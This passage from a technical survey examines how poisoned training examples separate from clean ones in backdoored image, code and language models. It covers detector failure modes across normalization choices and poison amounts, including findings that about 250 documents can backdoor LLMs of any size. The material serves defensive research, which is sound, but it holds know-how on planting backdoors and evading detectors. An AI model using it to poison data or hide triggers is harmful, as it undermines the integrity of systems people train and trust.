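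The other three detectors removed nothing from either of the larger networks. For MobileNet-V2, SCAn had not finished after two hours, so Qi and colleagues first reduced the 1,280 numbers to 128 with principal components. SCAn's zero for this network therefore comes from a different representation than the other results in its column.

### Data augmentation

Many researchers train image classifiers with data augmentation, which alters the images at random each time the network sees them. Qi and colleagues used random horizontal flips and crops on CIFAR-10 and random rotations on traffic signs. A flip moves a trigger patch from one side of the image to the other, and a crop shifts it or cuts part of it off, so the network has to recognise the trigger in several positions.

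Augmentation could increase or reduce separation. It might weaken the trigger's signal by making the trigger less consistent, but it might also make clean representations vary less, making the same shift easier to see. Qi and colleagues found a notable gap between poisoned and clean examples when they trained with standard augmentation, even for TaCT.

Qi and colleagues reported the better of each detector's results with and without augmentation as an upper bound, because augmentation could change the results significantly and a defender would not know whether to use it. This is a fair way to test whether an attack can evade a detector, but it overstates how well the detector would normally do.

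The overstatement can be large for methods that delete either a whole cluster or nothing. Suppose a detector removes all the poison in half of its training runs, with or without augmentation. If researchers averaged three runs for each setting and kept the higher average, the expected elimination rate would be 66% instead of 50%. If they instead kept the better result in each pair of runs, the expected rate would be 75%.

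### Label smoothing

In ordinary training, the target probability for the given label is 1. Label smoothing lowers that target slightly. With ten classes and a common setting, it becomes 0.91 for the given label and 0.01 for each other label.

Without label smoothing, the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, so a reliable trigger can push poisoned examples further and further in the direction that favours the target class. Smoothing raises the loss when the network is too confident, so training no longer keeps pushing them further.

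If a smoothed network fitted every training example exactly, its final classifier would give clean and poisoned airplanes the same probabilities. Δ would then lie only in directions that don't affect those probabilities. It could still be large, because ten classes constrain only nine directions of the representation, leaving 55 free in ResNet-20 and 1,271 in MobileNet-V2.

Smoothing would also reduce the clean variance in the nine constrained directions, so the two-group model does not predict whether a given measure would rise or fall. Training the same network on the same poisoned data with and without smoothing would test this directly.

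### Random seeds

Two training runs on identical data can produce different networks because the initial weights and the order of the examples are random. Qi and colleagues averaged three runs per setting, which is few for a detector that either succeeds or fails completely. If such a detector succeeded half the time, all three runs would agree in one experiment out of four, and the table would then show either 0% or 100%.

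Each reported zero is the better of two three-run averages, one with augmentation and one without, so the detector must have failed in all six runs. That is somewhat stronger evidence than three failures, but a detector with a 39% chance of success in each independent run would still fail all six about 5% of the time.

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) trained 20 models on the same poisoned data and used several measures to score how much each training example influenced the predictions on triggered test images. The scores varied a lot between models. With scores averaged over all 20 models, every measure could identify the poisoned examples in MNIST, but only three could in a second dataset, Co-MNIST.

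Training settings also affect how well a network learns the backdoor. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) found that attack success depended on the amount of poison, the size of the trigger and the complexity of the model, which the researchers controlled through its hyperparameters. Some settings gave both high accuracy on clean data and resistance to the backdoor. These experiments did not measure separation, but a detector might do badly only because the network never learned the trigger properly. Comparisons between training procedures therefore need to report attack success alongside the separation score.

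### Separation in influence space

The influence of a training example is how the network would change if that example were given slightly more weight during training. The vector describing this change has one number per parameter, so it can be much longer than a representation.

The simplest case is the final linear layer. Let r be an example's representation and e its error, the predicted probabilities minus the target probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's weights contains every product of a number in e with a number in r. For two examples i and j, the dot product of these gradients is

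(eᵢ · eⱼ)(rᵢ · rⱼ)

The similarity of the representations is therefore only one of the two factors, and the other depends on the errors. Influence functions also multiply by the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives, which rescales directions in a way somewhat similar to whitening.

*A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph* (2021) connects training examples by their influence on one another and looks for a group with high mutual influence. Poisoned examples should form such a group because the network learns a specific link between the trigger and the target label. Removing one poisoned example should therefore affect predictions on other poisoned examples more than removing a clean example affects predictions on other clean ones.

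In *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared influence space with ordinary representation space on eight attacks. Poisoned and clean examples were more separated in influence space on four statistics, including the silhouette, which was 122% higher on average. The average attack success rate over three datasets was 3.8% with detection in influence space and 47.2% with detection in representation space.

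If the starting scores resembled those of Qi and colleagues, the silhouette can't have risen by 122% for every attack, because BadNet's score of 0.47 would have passed the maximum of 1. An average of percentages can also depend heavily on low starting values. If one silhouette rose from 0.09 to 0.29 and another from 0.47 to 0.57, the average increase would be about 122%, although the second rose by only about 21%.

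Silhouette scores are also hard to compare between spaces because, as Rautenstrauch and Ohler describe, they depend on the shape of the groups as well as their separation. Differences in the network's confidence could be enough to make the scores differ. If the network gives a typical clean airplane a probability of 0.98 and a poisoned one 0.9999, the clean example's error is about 200 times as large, and its gradient is longer by a similar factor. The fall in attack success is better evidence that influence space helps, because it doesn't depend on comparing distances between spaces.

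Results for language models are mixed. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (2025) tested influence functions on two small models, T5-small and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. Removing the detected poisoned examples, 1% to 3% of the data, restored performance to nearly the level of a model trained on clean data.

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) describes fine-tuning models on instructions with triggers added to the end, then using a prompt that had activated the backdoor to search for training examples with the same trigger. Influence functions worked well with one trigger, but their accuracy fell significantly as the number of trigger types increased. A simpler method that compared representations directly remained fairly accurate. Influence therefore does not always find poison better than representations do. This doesn't directly contradict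 Liu and colleagues' results, because the defender in this test starts with a triggered prompt.

### BARBIE's relative competition score

Distances between representations don't show how strongly each one affects the network's answer. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, measure this by mixing two representations. Let v_b be a representation that the network assigns to class b, and v_k one that it assigns to class k. The relative competition score is the smallest β for which

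(1 − β)v_b + βv_k

receives the label k. A score of 0.8 means that v_k has to make up 80% of the mixture before the answer changes to k, so v_b is the dominant one.

If only the final linear layer comes after the mixture, and no third class wins, the score has a simple form. Let m_b be the amount by which v_b's output for class b exceeds its output for class k, and m_k the corresponding margin of v_k in favour of k. Then

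β = m_b/(m_b + m_k)

The score therefore does not reflect shifts that leave the margins unchanged, although a silhouette score or a linear probe would detect them. But even a small shift can change the score a lot if it is in a direction the classifier is sensitive to.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the idea on five VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one clean and four with backdoors. They drew 100 sets of ten images, with one image from each class. For the backdoored networks, they replaced the target-class image with a triggered one. The table shows the average score when the representation of the listed class competed with the others.

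| Backdoor | Class | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Patch that works on any class | Target class | 0.65 |
| Patch that works on one source class | Source class | 0.32 |
| Trigger that varies between images | Target class | 0.17 |
| Adaptive-Patch | Target class | 0.35 |

In the clean network, the averages were 0.52 and 0.44. The ordinary patch made the target class's representations unusually dominant, while the varying trigger and Adaptive-Patch made them unusually weak. A detector therefore has to flag abnormal scores in either direction. This pilot had only one network of each kind, so it doesn't show how much the score varies among clean networks.

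BARBIE needs neither clean nor poisoned images. It constructs two sets of representations for each label, one meant to resemble those of a normal network and one meant to exaggerate any abnormal ones. It then computes several indicators from the competition scores of these representations and checks whether the indicators fall outside the range for clean networks.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on more than 10,000 networks, four datasets and 14 types of attack. They report that its average true positive rate was higher than that of seven other methods, by 43.17% for triggers that vary between images and by 11.48% for clean-label attacks, with fewer false alarms. For attacks designed to reduce the separation between poisoned and clean examples, its true positive rate averaged 99.98%.

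These rates are fractions of networks, whereas an elimination rate is a fraction of training examples. A defender who uses BARBIE learns that a network probably has a backdoor, but still has to find the poisoned examples in the training data.

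## How normalization and dimension reduction change the result

Two researchers can report different separation scores for the same layer of the same network because most researchers process the representations before measuring them. They may subtract a mean, rescale the values or reduce the number of dimensions. Each step changes some measures and leaves others unchanged.

| Step | Silhouette and k-means | Top singular direction | Mahalanobis distance and linear discriminant |
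|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract one vector from every example | Unchanged | Unchanged if the class mean is subtracted afterwards | Unchanged |
| Rotate, or multiply everything by one number | Unchanged | Same ranking | Unchanged |
| Scale each feature separately | Can change | Can change | Unchanged |
| Scale each vector to unit length | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Drop the class's low-variance directions (PCA) | Can change | Unchanged | Can change |
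| Whiten | Can change | Can change | Unchanged |
| t-SNE or UMAP | Can change | Can change | Can change |

"Unchanged" assumes that the researcher estimates the mean and covariance again after the step.

### Centring

Subtracting the same vector from every example in a class doesn't change the distances between them, so it affects only measures that depend on the origin, such as vector lengths and singular directions.

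If the class mean stays in the data, the top singular direction can point towards that mean instead of along the direction of greatest variance. In the bird class that Tran and colleagues poisoned with airplanes, the squared length of the mean is about 6,200, while the largest variance around it is about 470. The shift Δ is 68 units long, but only one or two units of it lie along the mean, so a score computed without centring would miss nearly all of the shift. Subtracting the mean of the whole dataset fixes this only if the class mean is close to the dataset mean.

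Centring each class separately also helps when a researcher pools the classes, because differences between class means would otherwise dominate the top directions.

### Scaling each feature

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation stops features with large numbers from dominating the distances. It can change the silhouette completely, but it has no effect on the Mahalanobis distance. An invertible linear map A turns Δ into AΔ and Σ into AΣAᵀ, so the squared distance between the groups becomes

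(AΔ)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(AΔ) = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ

and A cancels.

Shrinkage breaks this invariance. In the earlier example with clean variances of 100 and 1, a shrinkage of 0.05 reduced D from 10 to 5.4. If the researcher first scales each feature to a variance of 1, the same shrinkage leaves D at 10. SVMs and logistic regression with a penalty on large weights also depend on the scale of the features.

Per-feature scaling ignores correlations. It changes nothing in the earlier example, where two features each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so the clean variance is 1.9 along (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1). If the poison makes up 2.9% of the class and shifts the mean by five clean standard deviations along (1, −1), the variance in that direction rises only to 0.17, so the top singular direction is still (1, 1), which doesn't separate the poison from the clean examples.

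Scaling can also exaggerate rarely active features. If a feature is nonzero for just one clean image among 5,150, scaling gives that image a value of about 72. If another feature has the same nonzero value for all 150 poisoned images and is zero for the rest, scaling gives the poisoned images a value of about 6. Ranking by distance from the class mean would then probably put the clean image first.

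### Scaling every vector to unit length

Dividing each representation by its length keeps only its direction. This is not a linear map, because the divisor differs between examples. The next table shows how this normalization can remove or reveal a separation between poisoned and clean examples.

| Difference between the groups | Clean | Poisoned | Silhouette before | Silhouette after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
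| Length | (4, 3), (3, 4) | (8, 6), (6, 8) | 0.59 | −0.50 |
| Angle | (4, 3), (40, 30) | (3, 4), (30, 40) | −0.41 | 1.00 |

In the first case, the poisoned vectors are twice as long as the clean ones. After scaling, both groups consist of the same two points, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), so no measure can separate them. The silhouette is −0.50 rather than about 0 only because the groups are so small that each point has an exact copy in the other group but none in its own.

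In the second case, the lengths vary tenfold within each group, which keeps the silhouette score from reflecting the difference in direction. After scaling, each group becomes a single point. A linear probe could already separate the original vectors with the line y = x, so scaling only helps measures that use distances.

Real poisoned examples can differ from clean ones in both length and direction. In the bird class, the published figures imply that the clean mean is about 79 units long, the poisoned mean is about 103, and the angle between them is about 41°. Scaling would remove the difference in length but not the angle.

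The best evidence on unit-length scaling comes from a related task, detecting images unlike the training data. Müller and Hein compared Mahalanobis distances with and without scaling on 44 ImageNet models. With a cutoff that accepted 95% of familiar images, scaling reduced the average share of unfamiliar images that also passed from 42.5% to 34.9%. It improved results for 41 models. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers whose representation lengths already varied about as much as the Gaussian model predicts.

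Scaling helped most with artificial images such as plain blocks of colour, which often activate a network weakly and so have short representations. For one model, scaling the distance reduced failures on tests with such images from 14 of 17 to none.

Scaling also helped in Keenan and colleagues' backdoor experiments, where it raised the AUROC in all eight comparisons, by between 0.001 and 0.193. Scaling would presumably do harm if a trigger mainly changed the length of the representation. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) proposes, as a compromise, a family of rescalings that preserve direction and change length by an amount that depends on one adjustable parameter.

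### PCA and whitening

Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the data so that the first coordinate has the greatest variance, the second has the next greatest, and so on. The rotation preserves all distances, but dropping the later coordinates changes the results.

In the earlier example of a class with 64 directions, the poison shifts the mean by six clean standard deviations in a narrow direction. The poison gives that direction the second-largest variance, so reducing the data to ten dimensions should keep it. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance then rises from 0.96 to above 0.99 because the reduction removes 54 uninformative directions.

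But if the clean standard deviation along the shift were 0.1 instead of 1, and the shift were 0.6 instead of 6, the shift would still be six standard deviations, but its direction would have the smallest variance of all. Dropping just that direction would make the groups identical.

Whitening keeps all directions but changes their relative importance. In the same example, whitening with the clean covariance reverses the ranking of the two attacks. The silhouette rises from 0.06 to 0.12 for the shift in the narrow direction, and falls from 0.36 to 0.02 for the attack that shifts the mean by 2.5 standard deviations in the wide direction.

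### How many dimensions SPECTRE needs

SPECTRE projects each class onto its top k singular directions before it estimates the clean covariance and whitens the data. Hayase and colleagues found that no single k worked for every attack.

With 31 poisoned images from a two-way pixel attack, the projection had to keep at least k = 85 dimensions. This few images add very little variance, so the direction in which they are shifted ranks low, and a smaller projection discards it. For the same shift, 31 images added to a class of 5,000 contribute about a thirteenth of the variance that 500 would.

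With 500 poisoned images from a GAN-based clean-label attack, k (the number of dimensions kept) had to be 55 or less, and k = 60 could fail completely. Hayase and colleagues attribute this to heavy tails in the lower-variance directions of the clean data, where extreme values are more common than in Gaussian data. With so few examples, these values distort the robust covariance estimate. The number of distinct covariance entries to estimate also grows quickly, from 1,540 at k = 55 to 5,050 at k = 100.

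A defender can't check how much poison each k removes, so SPECTRE tries every k up to a maximum and keeps the one with the highest average outlier score, since correctly identified poison should look extreme after whitening. It uses the same test to find the poisoned class.

| Choice of k | Poison removed, average over attacks | Poison removed, worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
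| Automatic | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best for each attack, chosen with the labels | 98.6% | 90.3% |

The averages for the fixed values look respectable, but both nearly or completely fail on at least one attack.

### Why t-SNE and UMAP plots are not measurements

Papers on backdoors often show separation in a t-SNE plot. t-SNE uses a Gaussian curve to convert each example's distances to all the others into probabilities of being neighbours. It then arranges the points in a plane so that neighbour probabilities computed from distances in the plot match the original ones as closely as possible.

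t-SNE makes the Gaussian around each example narrow where examples are crowded and wide where they are sparse, so that every example has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. A compact group and a diffuse one can therefore cover similar areas in the plot.

The distance between clusters in a t-SNE plot is also unreliable. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that for any clustered dataset there is another with a silhouette score as close to zero as desired and exactly the same set of possible t-SNE plots. The proof works because adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies all the Gaussian terms for an example by the same factor, which cancels when t-SNE turns them into probabilities.

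Suppose all squared distances are 1 within groups and 9 between them. The distances are then 1 and 3, so the silhouette is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. Adding 100 to each squared distance gives 101 and 109, which lowers the silhouette to 0.04, but t-SNE can produce the same plot for both. Extra directions of clean variation have nearly this effect, because they add a similar amount to every squared distance. A t-SNE plot may therefore not show that this variation has lowered the silhouette.

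Bergam and colleagues also show that nearly identical data can give very different plots. They started with 200 points at equal distances from one another, changed the squared distances by no more than 1%, and got several strikingly different plots. In another experiment, adding one point at the centre of two high-dimensional clusters removed the visible separation between them.

The researchers prove that t-SNE can't show one point as extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments it often placed distant outliers inside ordinary clusters. A few poisoned examples that are far from the clean ones could therefore look harmless in the plot.

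UMAP has some of the same problems. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns that the positions and sizes of clusters in both kinds of plot need not match those in the original space. A silhouette score or k-means split computed from the plotted coordinates therefore may not reflect how the examples separate in that space.

The plots can still be useful despite these results. Bergam and colleagues built many of their examples deliberately, and earlier theory shows that t-SNE displays clusters that are well enough separated in the original data. A plot can suggest that poisoned examples form a group, but a researcher needs the original representations to measure how far that group is from the clean examples.

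### SCR: subtracting a clean reference for each example

Centring subtracts the same mean from every example in a class, so all the clean variation remains. Yang and colleagues instead subtract a different clean estimate from each example. Their method, SCR, works as follows:

1. Take 30 known-clean images from each class and compute their representations.
2. For each suspect example, find the weighted average of the clean representations in its class that comes closest to it. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.
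3. Subtract this average and keep the remainder, called the residual.
4. In each class, fit two groups to the residuals, one centred at zero and one with a shifted mean. Flag the class if its shift is unusually long compared with those of other classes.
5. In flagged classes, score each example by its residual's position along the shift. Delete examples whose scores are too high compared with those of the clean images.

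If clean airplane images vary mostly in one direction, an average of suitable clean images can match a suspect image's position in that direction. Subtracting this average makes a shift in a narrow direction, where clean images vary little, easier to see. But it can also remove part of a shift that poisoning causes in the wide direction. If the clean standard deviation in that direction is 10, the most extreme of 30 clean images would typically lie about 20 units from the mean, so their averages could reproduce much of a shift of 25.

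Yang and colleagues tested SCR on twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They also replaced the fitted average with simpler references. The table shows the average percentage of poisoned examples removed.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Subtract the mean of the clean images | 90.5 | 77.5 | 44.4 |
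| Subtract the nearest clean image | 18.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Subtract the mean of the five nearest | 80.1 | 88.4 | 65.6 |
| SCR, scored by residual length | 70.2 | 16.0 | 25.5 |

Subtracting a single clean image probably works poorly because it adds that image's peculiarities to the residual. Residual length, like the Mahalanobis distance of one example, includes deviations in every direction.

SCR deleted an average of 2.0% of the clean images on CIFAR-10 and less than 0.5% on the other two datasets. When poison is rare, even a low percentage of the clean images can outnumber the poisoned ones. For the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images, SCR removed about 491 of them and about 505 clean ones. It flagged no classes in the unpoisoned datasets. The main tests covered only attacks with a success rate above 80%, so they don't show how SCR handles weakly learned backdoors.

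### TraceGuard: dividing by the clean interquartile range

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) normalizes the difference between the groups instead of the representations. It studies poisoned image-text datasets with features from existing image and text encoders, without training on the suspect data. Its measurements therefore describe the data rather than the inside of a backdoored network.

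For each feature, they use the labels to compute

(median of poisoned − median of clean) / interquartile range of clean

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the values. For Gaussian data it is about 1.35 standard deviations, but a few extreme clean examples hardly affect it. The Wasserstein distance is also divided by this range. It measures how far, on average, values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it also reflects differences in shape.

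Four of their results show that the normalized shift can be a poor predictor of detection. The last column gives the share of poisoned examples above a cutoff that only 5% of clean examples exceed.

| Attack | Feature | Median shift | Wasserstein distance | Poison found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Gain in similarity to related texts when one phrase is deleted | 18.04 | 17.13 | 5% |
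| Text-Guided Backdoor | Frequency of the example's most common phrase | 6.65 | 6.90 | 100% |
| Shadowcast | Disagreement between image and text neighbours | 2.93 | 2.87 | 90% |
| MP-Nav | Density of similar images | 0.98 | 0.93 | 75% |

The largest shift in the table comes with a detection rate no better than chance. This can happen when most clean values are close together but a minority are very large. Suppose 90% of clean examples are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the other 10% are at 20, and all poisoned examples are at 10. The median shift is 17 interquartile ranges and the AUROC is 0.90, but no poisoned example exceeds the cutoff.

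The TraceGuard filter converts each of six features into percentile ranks instead of using these labelled measures. The ranks stay the same under any rescaling that preserves order, and the filter looks for examples that rank highly in several combinations of features. Li and colleagues report that it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones across 19 attack settings. But ranks don't show whether the top examples are extreme in absolute terms, and the filter also removed 5% to 10% of the examples in single-source collections that contained no poison.

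## How the amount of poison changes the numbers

Researchers report the amount of poison in several units. The 150 poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 case make up 0.3% of the training set and 2.9% of the target class, a fraction written as ε. Hayase and colleagues instead use the ratio of poisoned to clean images in the target class, r, which is 3.0% here. Because ε = r/(1 + r), the two are close when there is little poison, but when poison makes up half the class, r is 100% and ε is 50%.

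Tran and colleagues use ε sometimes for a share of the mixed class and sometimes for a number of examples. They also describe 250 poisoned images as 5% of a label, which is the ratio of poisoned to clean images. The share of the mixed class would be 4.8%.

The poison rate is harder to convert because the conversion depends on the number of classes. If a training set has K classes of equal size and the attacker relabels images from other classes, a poison rate of ρ gives ε = Kρ/(1 + Kρ). The next table converts a poison rate of 0.3% for several target classes.

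| Target class | Clean images | Poisoned images | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any class | 5,000 | 150 | 2.9% |
| German traffic signs, largest class | 2,250 | 118 | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-100, any class | 500 | 150 | 23% |
| German traffic signs, smallest class | 210 | 118 | 36% |

The conditions for the top singular direction, k-means and SCAn all depend on ε, so two papers that both report 0.3% may test detectors on problems of very different difficulty.

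Poison rates also vary widely. The plots in *FLARE* use a rate of 10%, more than thirty times the 0.3% in most of Qi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. At 10%, poisoned examples make up about a tenth of every class in an all-to-all attack, but they would make up half of the target class if the attack had a single target out of ten classes.

### Counts and percentages in language models

For language models, a percentage can also give the wrong idea of how much poison an attacker needs. Larger models usually train on more text, so the same percentage means more poisoned documents.

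In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

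The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The researchers judged success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. In the successful attacks, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. A rise of 50 already means the text is noticeably degraded.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had needed the same percentage of the data at every model size, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

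Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, the researchers continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, and attack success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, and the amount of clean data had little effect on attack success when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

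The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor can differ from 250. It took more when many of them appeared in the same training batch, and further training on clean data weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours, and did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training.

They also did not measure separation, but their result creates a problem for unlabelled measures, because whether the model learns the backdoor depends mostly on the number of poisoned documents, while the variance they add depends on their percentage of the data. Suppose a defender computes the top singular direction of the whole training set and uses the poisoned share of tokens as ε. In the two-group model, 250 poisoned documents may then need a shift of up to 170√λ₁ to determine that direction for the smallest model, and up to 790√λ₁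 for the largest. A researcher with the labels would have the same 250 poisoned examples for fitting a probe in both cases.

### Two effects of adding poison

More poison changes what the network learns, and therefore Δ and Σ. It also changes many of the statistics even if Δ and Σ stay the same.

Suppose the clean examples of a class have a variance of λ₁ = 4 in their widest direction. Δ is perpendicular to that direction and 8 units long, and the clean variance along it is 1. The poison direction becomes the top singular direction when

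1 + 64ε(1 − ε) > 4

which requires ε to be above about 4.9%. With 5,000 clean examples, that is about 260 poisoned ones.

In the next table, this geometry stays fixed and only the number of poisoned examples changes. The last column gives the distance between the groups when the defender uses the covariance of the whole class, including the poisoned examples.

| Poisoned examples | ε | Variance along Δ | AUROC along the top singular direction | Measured Mahalanobis distance |
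|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 1.2% | 1.8 | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| 125 | 2.4% | 2.5 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 250 | 4.8% | 3.9 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 500 | 9.1% | 6.3 | above 0.999 | 3.2 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 17 | 0.50 | 1.9 |

In every row, the true distance is 8 and the best linear probe would separate the groups almost perfectly. If a paper reported only the fourth column, the groups would appear to move apart suddenly between 250 and 500 examples, but if it reported only the last column, they would appear to move steadily together.

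The AUROC falls back to 0.50 in the last row because the class mean lies halfway between the groups. The change near 260 examples would be less abrupt in practice, because the two largest variances with 250 poisoned examples are 3.9 and 4.0, and sampling noise could change which is larger in a sample of this size.

The amount of poison also affects which detector looks best. In this geometry, k-means starts to isolate the poison at about 220 poisoned examples and SCAn at about 50. A comparison would put SCAn far ahead with 100 poisoned examples but might show hardly any difference with 500.

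### Subsampling and retraining

A researcher who knows which examples are poisoned can separate the two effects:

1. Train a network on data with the largest amount of poison, say 500 examples, and compute the target-class representations.
2. Keep a random 250 of the poisoned representations and all the clean ones. Recompute the class mean and the statistic. Repeat this with other random draws, and with 125, 62 and so on.
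3. Train new networks from scratch on data with 250, 125 and 62 poisoned examples, using several random seeds for each amount, and compute the same statistic.
4. Compare the results of steps 2 and 3 at each amount.

Step 2 uses the same network throughout, so any change in the results comes from the statistic. If the retrained networks give different results from the subsamples, the difference comes from training.

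In the example above, subsampling from 500 to 125 poisoned examples would reduce the AUROC from above 0.999 to 0.50. If retraining with 125 poisoned examples also gave 0.50, the drop would not be evidence that the network had represented the poison differently. If retraining gave 0.99, the shift must have become longer or the clean variation smaller.

The researcher should also record D, ‖Δ‖ and the attack success rate for each retrained network. D can stay the same while ‖Δ‖ shrinks, for instance if the clean variation shrinks too. Steps 2 and 3 should use the same rule for how many examples to delete. Otherwise, a difference in elimination rates could come from a change in the rule.

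Hayase et al. and Qi et al. trained new networks for each amount of poison, as in step 3, so their results combine both effects. Some of these results are still informative because we can compare them with what the two-group model predicts if the geometry stays fixed.

### From 500 poisoned images to 15

Hayase and colleagues tested six amounts of poison. The table shows how many poisoned images the top singular direction and SPECTRE removed for the single-pixel attack and for the ℓ2 version of the clean-label attack. "Success" is the attack success rate without a defence.

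| Poisoned images | Pixel: success | Pixel: top direction | Pixel: SPECTRE | Clean-label: success | Clean-label: top direction | Clean-label: SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 500 | 88.1% | 500 | 500 |
| 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 249 | 93.2% | 250 | 250 |
| 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 122 | 84.3% | 1 | 125 |
| 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 59 | 85.6% | 0 | 62 |
| 31 | 7.5% | 0 | 30 | 5.1% | 0 | 31 |
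| 15 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 1.8% | 0 | 0 |

In the reported results for the pixel attack, the backdoor often works with about 64 to 256 poisoned images, but the top-direction score fails to detect it. With fewer images the attack is ineffective, and with more the score can be used to remove the backdoor.

The clean-label attack gives better evidence that the statistic causes much of this failure. When the number of poisoned images dropped from 250 to 125, the attack success rate fell only from 93.2% to 84.3%, but using the top-direction score found just one poisoned image instead of all of them. SPECTRE still found all 125, so they were still far from the clean images in some direction. Halving the number of poisoned images roughly halves the variance they add, which could be enough that their direction no longer has the most variance, even if Δ stays the same.

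This doesn't show that the geometry stayed the same. SPECTRE works as long as the distance is large enough, so the distance could have shrunk considerably before SPECTRE began to miss images. Hayase and colleagues also trained only one network per poisoned dataset, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

Poisoned training examples can be easy to separate even when the backdoor barely works, as the row with 31 images shows. SPECTRE found 30 of the 31 in the pixel attack, although only 7.5% of test images with the trigger received the target label. The network may have memorised 31 mislabelled trucks without learning much about the pixel. The clean-label images could also have stood out without a working backdoor because, although their labels are plausible, Hayase and colleagues had altered them to be hard to classify.

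The number of poisoned images below which the top direction fails depends on the classes, so a threshold such as 256 images doesn't apply even to other classes in the same dataset. For ships labelled as frogs, the score removed 491 of 500 poisoned images but none when there were only 125. For birds labelled as dogs, it removed 417 of 500 and 94 of 125, so the share fell only from 83% to 75%.

### 150 poisoned images against 300

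Qi and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 comparison with 300 poisoned images instead of 150. Each entry lists the percentage of poisoned images removed, first for the 150-image run and then for the 300-image run.

| Attack | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 98.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 99.1 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| Dynamic | 87.8 → 72.3 | 30.6 → 95.7 | 62.9 → 96.3 | 99.8 → 100.0 |
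| CL | 94.4 → 100.0 | 33.3 → 100.0 | 66.7 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| ISSBA | 63.5 → 19.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 91.8 → 97.0 | 100.0 → 99.7 |
| Blend | 53.8 → 67.0 | 0.0 → 85.3 | 0.0 → 94.7 | 96.4 → 98.7 |

Doubling the poison raises ε from 2.9% to 5.7% and multiplies ε(1 − ε) by 1.9. The smallest shift k-means can isolate then falls from 4.7√λ₁ to 3.5√λ₁, and SCAn's minimum D falls from 4.7 to 3.5.

These lower thresholds could explain why Activation Clustering and SCAn both went from finding none of the Blend poison to finding most of it. The 85.3% for Activation Clustering is an average over three training runs. Finding all the poison in two runs and none in the third would average only 66.7%, so the method must have found some in every run. The network also learned the backdoor better, with attack success rising from 89.0% to 95.3%, so the shift may have grown too.

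By contrast, Spectral Signatures did worse against ISSBA when there was more poison. The percentages correspond to about 95 of 150 poisoned images and 58 of 300, so the method found fewer poisoned images even though it deleted twice as many images. In the two-group model, adding poison without changing the geometry can only turn the top direction towards Δ, which can't produce this drop. The networks trained with 300 poisoned images must therefore have represented the clean or poisoned examples differently from those trained with 150.

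The poison was still separable, since SPECTRE removed 99.7% of it. Perhaps the shift moved into directions where clean images vary less. Some of the difference could also come from variation between training runs. Silhouettes for the 300-image attacks would have helped to test this, but Qi and colleagues don't report them.

They also ran the Blend attack with fewer poisoned images. SPECTRE removed 84.0% of the poisoned images when there were 50, 97.0% when there were 100 and 96.4% when there were 150, leaving about eight, three and five in the training data. Attack success after retraining was 8.7%, 5.3% and 5.7%. The percentage removed was lowest for the smallest attack, but the number of poisoned images left was similar in all three cases.

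### Code models at 1%, 5% and 10%

The earlier results on code models combined several poison rates. *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) also reports the results for each rate. The models wrote short descriptions of Python functions, and the attacker wanted them to output one fixed sentence whenever a trigger was present. The experiments used three kinds of trigger and three poison rates, and every attack succeeded 100% of the time without a defence.

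Testing the 28 settings on each of these nine attacks gave 252 combinations. The representations came from CodeBERT or CodeT5, two models trained on code, and each setting deleted 10% or 15% of the training data. A written description has no class label, so if the method scores the whole training set together, ε in the formulas equals the poison rate.

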